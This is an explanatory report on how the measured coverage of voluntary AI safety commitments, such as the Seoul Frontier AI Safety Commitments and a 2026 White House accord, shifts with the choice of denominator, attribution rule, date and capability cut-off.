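# How the choice of denominator changes the measured coverage of voluntary AI safety commitments

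## Voluntary AI safety commitments and their signatories

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies, not required by law, to look for severe dangers in their models and keep those dangers within limits. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which 20 companies from six countries have now signed. These companies' share of the world's AI depends on what the share is measured against.

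Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that most of the companies making powerful generative models had signed either the Seoul Commitments or a similar Chinese document. This measure counts companies, so a start-up with one model counts as much as Google. Coverage could also be measured as the signatories' share of the most capable models, of training compute, of AI users, of the text that models process, or of use weighted by potential harm. These shares may differ, because one company may train an enormous model that few people use while another serves hundreds of millions of people with a smaller one.

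Coverage is the share of some total quantity of AI, called the denominator, that belongs to developers who have signed a given set of commitments. A company counts as a signatory once it agrees to the commitments, so coverage does not measure how good the commitments are or whether signatories keep them.

### Training, inference and their units

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text, images or sound well. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs use more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

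Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token. Training happens mostly before a model's release, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so a developer's share of training can differ a lot from its share of inference.

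Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models, and the developer may never learn who runs them or how much.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most of the rest of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, covers what the framework must include and how the company will be accountable for it.

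A signatory assesses the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and checks how close its models are to them. The company chooses the thresholds itself, though it should take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It can define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk or in other terms, as long as someone could assess whether a model has crossed them. The company also explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft.

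If a company can't bring the risk below its threshold, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding commitment in the document, but how strict it is depends on where each company sets its threshold.

The other promises concern accountability. Signatories promise to assign staff and resources to the work and to report publicly on it, except for details that would raise risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They also promise to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in their risk assessments. They endorsed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why.

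The signatories state that their references to AI "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". They define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that have a broad range of abilities and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A small model that tidies up dictation on a phone is therefore outside the commitments even if a signatory built it, so a figure that counts everything a signatory makes as covered would overstate coverage.

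### Who signed and who did not

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in the week before the French summit that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined on 7 February 2025. The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed no further signatories as of June 2026.

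The table below lists all 20. The column on safety frameworks follows *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The last column concerns the Joint Commitment, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

| Seoul signatory | Home country | Signed | Safety framework published by December 2025 | Signed the Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
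| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | No (summary of existing practices) | No |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | No | No |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
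| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | No | No |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | No (framework for on-device AI) | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | No | No |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
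| Zhipu AI | China | May 2024 | No | No |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | No | No |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | No | No |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |

This report counts Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which publishes the company's framework, as one signatory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. This report still counts xAI as a signatory under the name it signed with.

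The main companies missing from the list are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent. In January 2025, Singer said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, and that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks. The organisers approached some Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer thought the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

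Counting companies is a poor way to measure these absences, because the result depends largely on which companies are listed. With 20 signatories and five absentees, 80% of the 25 companies have signed (own calculation, membership as of June 2026). Adding ten small start-ups that never signed would lower the share to 57%, though hardly anything about the world's AI would have changed.

### How many have published a safety framework

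Twelve of the 20 signatories, or 60% (own calculation), had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024), which compares the frameworks' contents, lists the same twelve. Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published none. IBM and Samsung are less clear-cut. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

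Publication is a loose test because some published frameworks lack main elements that the companies promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine, though not the same nine. Eight companies had both (own count from METR's comparison): Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. One could therefore defend counting 20, 12 or 8 companies as inside the Seoul regime, depending on whether the requirement is a signature, a published framework, or a framework with both elements. Coverage here counts all 20 signatories, the most generous option, so Mistral counts the same as Anthropic.

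The count is also a year old, and publication is no longer purely voluntary for some of these companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this general kind.

### China's AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic document called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Zhipu must also have signed, since Singer counts 16 of the 17 as new to such promises and Zhipu was then the only Chinese company on the Seoul list. On those figures, the Seoul and Chinese commitments together had 32 different signatories at the end of 2024 (own calculation).

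The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the country's industry ministry, announced the commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides, led the work. Because of the ministry's involvement, "voluntary" has a slightly different meaning here. The alliance's working groups had drawn up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

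Much of the content of the Chinese commitments resembles the Seoul text, and some of the wording is identical. The companies promise to red-team their models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for the safety of frontier systems. They promise more than the Seoul signatories on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they make a specific commitment on open-source projects, which makes sense for an industry that publishes so many of its models. The Chinese text mainly lacks Seoul's emphasis on red lines, which are thresholds fixed in advance, with steps to follow once a model reaches them. A company that signed only in China has therefore not made the promise that gives the Seoul Commitments most of their force, and counting it as covered by "safety commitments" in general would obscure that difference.

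### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

President Trump published the American accord as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the accord is not limited to machines far more intelligent than people.

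Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). All six signatories were already on the Seoul list, so their share of any quantity cannot exceed the Seoul signatories' share if both are counted the same way.

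*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into systems on their own. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor checks it again. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The accord emphasizes auditing more, and thresholds less, than the Seoul commitments did.

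The original text contained no dates, but in early December 2026 the six companies agreed to some deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the list of signatories has not grown since September.

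The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on AI that grew out of a meeting convened by King Charles III, are the newest voluntary AI safety commitments, but they have no settled list of signatories from which to measure coverage. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement of 4 December 2026, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, describes companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon as contributors. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls several of the companies signatories.

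## How a coverage figure is calculated

Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = signatories' quantity ÷ total quantity

A coverage figure depends on four choices: which unit to count, which companies count as covered, which company to credit when several contribute to the same use, and which date to measure. Changing one of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points even if the industry hasn't changed.

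### The unit

Take an invented industry with three developers. A and B have signed a set of commitments and C has not.

| Denominator | A (signed) | B (signed) | C (did not sign) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Users | 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Tokens | 15% | 5% | 80% | 20% |

A and B have trained enormous models. C has trained a cheap one, but C processes most of the tokens because many people use its model and some customers run it on long documents all day. The claims that signatories account for 90% of AI and that they account for 20% are both defensible in this industry. The three results average 57%, but that figure isn't a share of any single quantity.

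Published claims about the Seoul signatories tend to omit the unit. In its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government wrote that the 16 companies "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but gave no percentage or denominator.

Longterm Wiki's *Seoul Declaration on AI Safety*, a page on an online reference site, puts the 16 original signatories at "approximately 80% of frontier AI development capacity". The page cites no source for the number and doesn't define development capacity, which could mean chips, researchers, spending or something else. The 80% may be roughly right for some unit, but nobody can check it without knowing which one. The page also states that 12 of the 16 had published safety frameworks by December 2024. A year later, METR's list of twelve companies included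 only ten of the original 16 (own count), since the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed in 2025.

### Who counts as covered

A signature is enough to count as covered here, but a stricter rule could also require a published safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says the eight Seoul signatories without one "failed to honor their commitment", and someone who agrees might reasonably leave them out of the numerator. If B in the invented example had signed but published no framework, the stricter rule would lower coverage from 90% to 60% of training compute, from 60% to 50% of users and from 20% to 15% of tokens.

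A looser rule could count a signature on any similar document, such as the Chinese commitments that DeepSeek signed. If C had signed one, coverage would rise to 100% in every row. A coverage figure therefore needs to include the name of the document.

### Attribution rules

Several companies often contribute to one use of AI. One develops the model, another owns the computers that run it, and a third offers the app that the user sees. An attribution rule determines which company the use is counted under.

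The research institute Epoch AI has published estimates of computing capacity under two rules. *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented capacity to the cloud company that provides it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts the capacity that each lab rents or uses, whoever owns the chips. OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle and CoreWeave have not signed the Seoul Commitments, so the chips that OpenAI rents from them are covered only if they are attributed to OpenAI rather than to their owner. Microsoft has signed the Seoul Commitments but not the Joint Commitment, so for chips in its data centres the choice of rule affects only coverage by the Joint Commitment.

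The rule makes no difference when all the companies involved have signed. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing capacity of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Both companies have signed both sets of commitments, so the deal leaves coverage unchanged.

Computing capacity is fairly easy to attribute when a lab rents chips, because the lab still runs its own model. It is harder to attribute when a cloud company runs the model and sells access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock offer OpenAI's models this way. Epoch AI considers it "debatable" whether the capacity behind these services is OpenAI's, since OpenAI gets some of the revenue but has no operational control. Including Microsoft's part would raise OpenAI's estimated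 capacity at the end of 2025 by around 25%, or 50% at most. For Anthropic, including other companies' clouds would also add roughly 25%.

This kind of use may well grow. Under a deal announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell its products and APIs on any cloud, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Before that, Microsoft had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API on Azure.

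The large clouds also host open-weight models, and for these the result can reverse depending on which company is counted. Suppose a start-up builds a customer-service app on a DeepSeek model that Amazon runs in its cloud. Amazon has signed the Seoul Commitments, but DeepSeek and the start-up have not. The table compares this case with two others. The host is the company whose computers run the model.

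| Stream of use | Credit to the developer | Credit to the host | Credit to the company offering the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle | Covered | Uncovered | Covered |
| An OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure, inside a bank's app | Covered | Covered | Uncovered |
| A DeepSeek model on Amazon's cloud, inside a start-up's app | Uncovered | Covered | Uncovered |

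Mixing the rules can also count the same use twice. Suppose OpenAI reports 100 units of use, 20 of them through Azure. Microsoft reports 50 units for Azure, the same 20 plus 30 from its own models. A non-signatory reports 50. Signatories' models then produced 130 of the 180 actual units, so coverage is 72%. Adding up the reports gives 150 out of 200, or 75% (own calculation, invented numbers). The error is small here but grows with the overlap. For the DeepSeek model on Amazon's cloud, adding up both companies' reports would count the same tokens once as uncovered and once as covered.

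The wording of the Seoul Commitments best supports crediting the developer. In AGORA's copy of the text, signatories undertake to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", and the risk assessments also concern "their" models or systems, so Amazon did not promise to assess DeepSeek's models.

A figure that credits the host instead would be a poor measure of coverage by the Seoul Commitments, because a host's signature doesn't clearly oblige it to watch for misuse or cut off customers when it runs another developer's model. Such a figure would still be useful for showing who is able to intervene, since a host can do both of these things and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't.

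The word "systems" is ambiguous in one case, when a signatory builds its own assistant on a non-signatory's open-weight model. The assistant is arguably the signatory's system even though the model isn't. The text doesn't settle this, so anyone who counts such products should state whether they treated them as the signatory's systems.

### Developer-level and model-level coverage

Developer-level coverage includes everything a signatory makes, while model-level coverage includes only what the commitments apply to. In the Seoul text, that means frontier models and systems.

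Developer-level coverage can be much higher than model-level coverage. In the invented example, A, B and C process 15, 5 and 80 of every 100 tokens. If frontier models process 10 of A's tokens, none of B's and 10 of C's, developer-level coverage is still 20%, but model-level coverage is 10%. Models outside the commitments process the other half of the tokens from the signatories, A and B.

Coverage of frontier AI alone counts only frontier models' tokens in both the numerator and the denominator. Frontier models process 20 tokens in total, and signatories' frontier models process 10 of them, so coverage is 50%. Restricting only the denominator would divide all 20 of the signatories' tokens by the 20 frontier tokens and wrongly give 100%, even though half of the frontier tokens come from a company that never signed.

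Real companies' computing capacity raises the same problem. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta divided its computing capacity roughly equally between these recommendation systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Developer-level coverage would count the chips that rank Instagram posts as covered by a commitment about severe risks from frontier models. The split is uncertain because Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI later that year and the same research may serve both purposes. Model-level coverage is closer to what the signatories promised, but it needs data that companies rarely publish.

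A coverage figure also depends heavily on how a commitment defines its scope. For example, the scope of the voluntary commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023 changed within two months. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that the July version applied to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model.

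Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI could sign, release a better model every year and never have one in scope. The September wording covered every new model that was its signatory's best so far, even if other companies had better ones. Neither version applied to models that signatories had already released. If the wording is read literally, model-level coverage of AI use was therefore 0% on the day the first companies signed, while developer-level coverage may have been very high.

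The Seoul definition avoids that odd result because it includes models that match the most advanced ones. But under this definition, a model can drop out of scope as better ones appear, even if people keep using it. Model-level coverage could therefore fall in a year when no company left the list and no user switched to another developer.

### The date

The list of signatories and the quantities in a coverage figure need to be from the same date. Combining user numbers from 2026 with the original list from May 2024 would count MiniMax's users as uncovered, though MiniMax joined in February 2025. Applying the current list to data from 2024 would count as covered some activity by companies that had not yet signed.

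The number of chips in operation can be measured on a single date, but a number of tokens means little unless it is per day, month or year. Two companies' token figures are comparable only if they cover the same period, which matters a great deal when use is growing quickly. If company A reports its tokens for January and company C reports its tokens for June, some of C's apparent lead may come from five months of growth.

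### Mergers, new names and departing staff

Companies also change between the signing and the date of the figure. xAI was independent when it signed the Seoul Commitments. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Elon Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

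A merger can affect coverage, though a change of name shouldn't. One could argue that xAI's signature lapsed when the company stopped being independent, that the signature still applies to the AI business within SpaceX, or that it now extends to all of SpaceX. If it lapsed, the models that xAI developed are no longer covered. If it extends to all of SpaceX, developer-level coverage grows to include any AI that the rocket business builds for itself.

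Keeping the signature with the AI business seems most sensible, because that business made the promise and still develops the models. Duball still listed the company as xAI among the signatories of the Joint Commitment in September 2026, seven months after the merger. This is evidence that the AI business still makes its own safety commitments, though not direct evidence about the Seoul signature.

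Inflection AI raises a different problem, because the company survived but most of its staff left. On 19 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. Those who left included the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* (Mascarenhas and Holmes) describes the company after the move as "a shell of its former self". Microsoft also obtained a licence to sell Inflection's models on Azure. Inflection said it would move away from its chatbot Pi, which millions of people used each week, and build custom chatbots for businesses (Fortune, 2024).

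Inflection signed the Seoul Commitments. Its chief executive, Sean White, has since put more emphasis on practical business uses and less on "chasing superintelligence", according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). Inflection still counts as one of 20 signatories, or 5% (own calculation), in a count of companies, which probably greatly overstates its role in frontier AI.

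For a merger to occur under British law, two or more enterprises must "cease to be distinct", as the law firm Weil explains. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that the hiring and the related agreements fell within its merger rules. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). So a regulator can treat part of a business as having moved even though the list of signatories stays the same.

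This hardly affects Seoul coverage, because Microsoft has signed too. It would matter if a non-signatory hired away a signatory's researchers and took over its models. The signatory would stay on the list, but the work would continue at a company that hadn't signed. It is probably best to credit each model to the company that controls its development on the date of the figure, and then check whether that company has signed.

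### Missing data

For most denominators, some of the total belongs to nobody in particular. Companies keep numbers private, and nobody can fully track open-weight models that people run on their own machines. The calculation then needs three quantities: C for what belongs to signatories, U for what belongs to non-signatories, and X for what is unknown. (C here is a quantity, not the developer in the earlier example.)

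Coverage is lowest if none of the unknown part belongs to signatories and highest if all of it does:

C ÷ (C + U + X) ≤ coverage ≤ (C + X) ÷ (C + U + X)

Suppose C is 60, U is 10 and X is 30. Coverage then lies between 60% and 90%. The width of the range, 30 percentage points, is the unknown share of the total.

Many estimates leave out the unknown part, which here would give 60 ÷ 70, or 86%. That is a fair guess only if signatories have the same share of the unknown part as of the known part, which is often doubtful. Companies that publish figures may differ from those that don't, and privately run models are by definition open-weight, a category in which non-signatories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent.

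Extra evidence can narrow the range without settling every case. If a survey showed that at least 20 of the 30 unknown units came from non-signatories' models, those 20 would move from X to U, and coverage would lie between 60% and 70%. Similarly, someone unsure whether to attribute use of the DeepSeek model on Amazon's cloud to its developer or its host can put that use in X, and the range will then include the result under either rule.

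The claim that signatories cover "most" of a quantity is secure only if C is larger than U and X combined. This is true in the example, where C is 60 and U and X add up to 40. But this assumes that the size of X is known. If X were really 130, the total would be 200 and coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. When the size of X is itself a guess, the range needs to reflect the largest plausible value of X, and a single percentage would be misleading.

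## Measuring coverage by frontier capability

Coverage by frontier capability is the signatories' share of the models, or of the developers, at the top of a capability ranking. This denominator follows more directly from the Seoul text than any other, because signatories limited their promises to models that match the most advanced of their time.

The commitments concern severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Only a very capable model could do that, so the danger should appear first in the highest-ranked models. If signatories build those models, the first companies to encounter the danger will be ones that have promised to look for it. The data are also unusually good, because rankings are public and the developer of a leading model is rarely in doubt.

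The main objection to using frontier capability as the denominator is that other companies catch up. A developer that reaches the same capability six months later creates much the same risk, but the cut-off determines whether the calculation includes that developer. Anyone using this denominator has to choose a measure of capability and a cut-off, then decide whether to count models or developers.

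### Measures of capability

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%, so rankings usually combine several.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It adapts item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

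expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same model should rise from 25% to 72%.

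Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Each ECI value comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between models are meaningful, but a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

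Epoch AI concedes that a single number for capability is "over-simplified". The estimates also change when new data arrive. Meta's Muse Spark had an ECI of 155.1 in the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, but 152.6 in September.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, is a weighted average. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, in four categories weighted 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The heaviest tests, at 15% each, involve long business projects, changes to open-source software, scientific work on a computer's command line, and factual questions with a penalty for made-up answers. A gain of 20 percentage points on one of these adds three points to the index, while the same gain on a test weighted 5% adds one (own calculation).

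Artificial Analysis chooses how much weight each test gets, and it changes the weights over time. The test with the most weight in June 2026, at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), is not in the October version. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The October leader has 59, but on a newer version, so the lower score doesn't mean that the best models got worse.

The index might also favour signatories slightly. Its tests are mainly in English, which could disadvantage some Chinese models. Artificial Analysis uses panels of AI judges for the business projects to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family, but every judge is a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The size of these effects is unknown.

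METR's time horizon is easier to picture. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR has measured too few models, especially Chinese ones, for a useful top 20. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched, though this relationship may have changed since.

### Coverage of the top 5, 10 and 20

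Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* scored 83 entries as of 30 October 2026. Many are the same model at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The entries cover 41 different models from 19 developers (own count). The table shows Seoul coverage for each way of counting.

| What is counted | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard entries | 5 of 5 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
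| Models, each at its best setting | 5 of 5 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Developers, each by its best model | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | Only 19 developers have a score |

*Own calculation from the ranking of 30 October 2026 and the 20 Seoul signatories.*

The first row is misleading because the ranking lists some models more than once, at different settings. The top 20 entries cover only nine models from four companies: Anthropic has nine entries, OpenAI eight, Google two and Meta one. Claude Opus 5.5 has four of them. The highest-ranked model from a non-signatory, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 22nd, behind several lower settings of models already listed.

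Counting each model once moves Kimi K3.1 Pro up to tenth. The other models from non-signatories in the top 20 are Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ant Group's Ling 3.1 Flash. Three models tie for the last two places, and only MiniMax's is from a signatory, so breaking the tie differently could leave signatories with 14 of the 20 models.

Companies with several models still inflate this count. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together have 12 of the 20 places, partly because they sell models in several sizes. A signatory could raise coverage by releasing another medium-sized model, without any additional company making a commitment.

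Using one model per developer solves this problem but includes much weaker models. The tenth developer is Xiaomi, whose best model scores 30, about half of the leader's 59. The tenth model in the middle row scores 46. A model that scores 30 hardly seems to match the most advanced ones, so the 60% figure includes companies that the Seoul definition of frontier AI would probably exclude.

The ECI gives similar results. In Epoch AI's data, accessed on 1 September 2026, signatories had all of the top five models, nine of the top ten and 17 of the top 20 (own calculation). Counting one model per developer, they had three of the top five and six of the top ten. The two non-signatories in that top five were Moonshot, in third place, and Alibaba, in fifth, so the lower result there depends on the choice of index.

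The Joint Commitment covers the same share of the top five and top ten models in the October ranking. Its coverage falls to 13 of the top 20 models, or 65% (own calculation), because Zhipu and MiniMax have signed only the Seoul Commitments. It covers 50% of the top ten developers.

The ranking has changed since October. Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon narrowly overtook the October leader. Both companies have signed, so these releases don't lower coverage among the top-ranked models.

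A coverage measure could also give stronger models more weight. Signatories account for 80% of the summed index scores of the top 20 models in October, compared with 75% when each model counts equally (own calculation). But a score is not a quantity of capability that can be added up. For the top 20 models on the ECI in September, weighting by score gives a coverage of 85%. Subtracting 155 from every score raises coverage to 93%, even though the differences between models stay the same. Epoch AI could have put the zero anywhere, so neither percentage means much, and a plain count is safer.

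### Relative and fixed cut-offs

A top ten is a relative cut-off, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has increased by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that ties for first place today will be five points behind the leader in about four months (own calculation), even though its capabilities have not changed.

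DeepSeek's R1, for example, ranked second on the ECI when it came out in January 2025 but was no longer in the top 20 by September (own ranking from the September 2026 scores). It stopped counting against coverage because newer models had overtaken it, even though DeepSeek hadn't signed the Seoul Commitments or withdrawn the model.

A fixed cut-off keeps the standard at one level of capability. The best model on 1 September 2025 was GPT-5, with an ECI of 150. The table compares coverage on that date with coverage a year later. The same 20 companies had signed on both dates.

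| Cut-off | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 models | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Top 20 models | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Models at or above GPT-5's level | 1 of 1 (100%) | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| Developers with such a model | 1 of 1 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

*Own calculation from Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026, used for both dates.*

Non-signatories went from having no model at GPT-5's level to having eight: three from Moonshot, two each from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one from the American start-up Thinking Machines. This change does not show up in the top ten.

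The exact cut-off affects measured coverage less than the decision to fix it. With the cut-off at Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model in November 2025, signatories account for 25 of 30 models (83%) and five of eight developers (63%, own calculation). A few models score very close to one of the two cut-offs, though. Claude Opus 4.5 misses the GPT-5 cut-off by 0.03 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

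Under another relative cut-off, a frontier model is one within five ECI points of the leader. Eight models met it in September 2026, all from signatories, so coverage was 100% (own calculation). That result depends on a small difference, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.15 points behind the leader. Its credible interval extends more than two points in either direction, so it could fall on either side of the cut-off.

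The relative cut-off is closer to the Seoul definition of frontier AI. It also makes some sense as a measure of risk if society adapts. Once defenders have better models for finding and repairing software flaws, the hacking abilities of last year's models may do less damage. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, since making and distributing vaccines takes much longer than updating software.

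For dangers of that kind, a fixed cut-off is more informative. If a model can give useful help with a weapon, it doesn't lose that ability when a rival releases something better. Safety frameworks often set their thresholds at a particular level of capability too. But GPT-5's level is only a convenient reference point, and nothing in the ECI shows that severe risks begin there. A fixed cut-off also becomes less selective over time, as more ordinary models pass it.

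### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The time others take to catch up determines how long signatories are alone at a given capability level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag by counting back from a model's release date to the release of the first proprietary model with at least the same score. The table applies this method to the ECI data for the best models from four Chinese companies, of which only Zhipu is a signatory.

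| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |

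*Own calculation from Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026.*

The scores are not precise enough to justify the decimals. Kimi K3's lag would be 7.1 months if its true ECI were at the bottom of its credible interval and 2.8 months if it were at the top (own calculation, ignoring uncertainty in the other models' scores).

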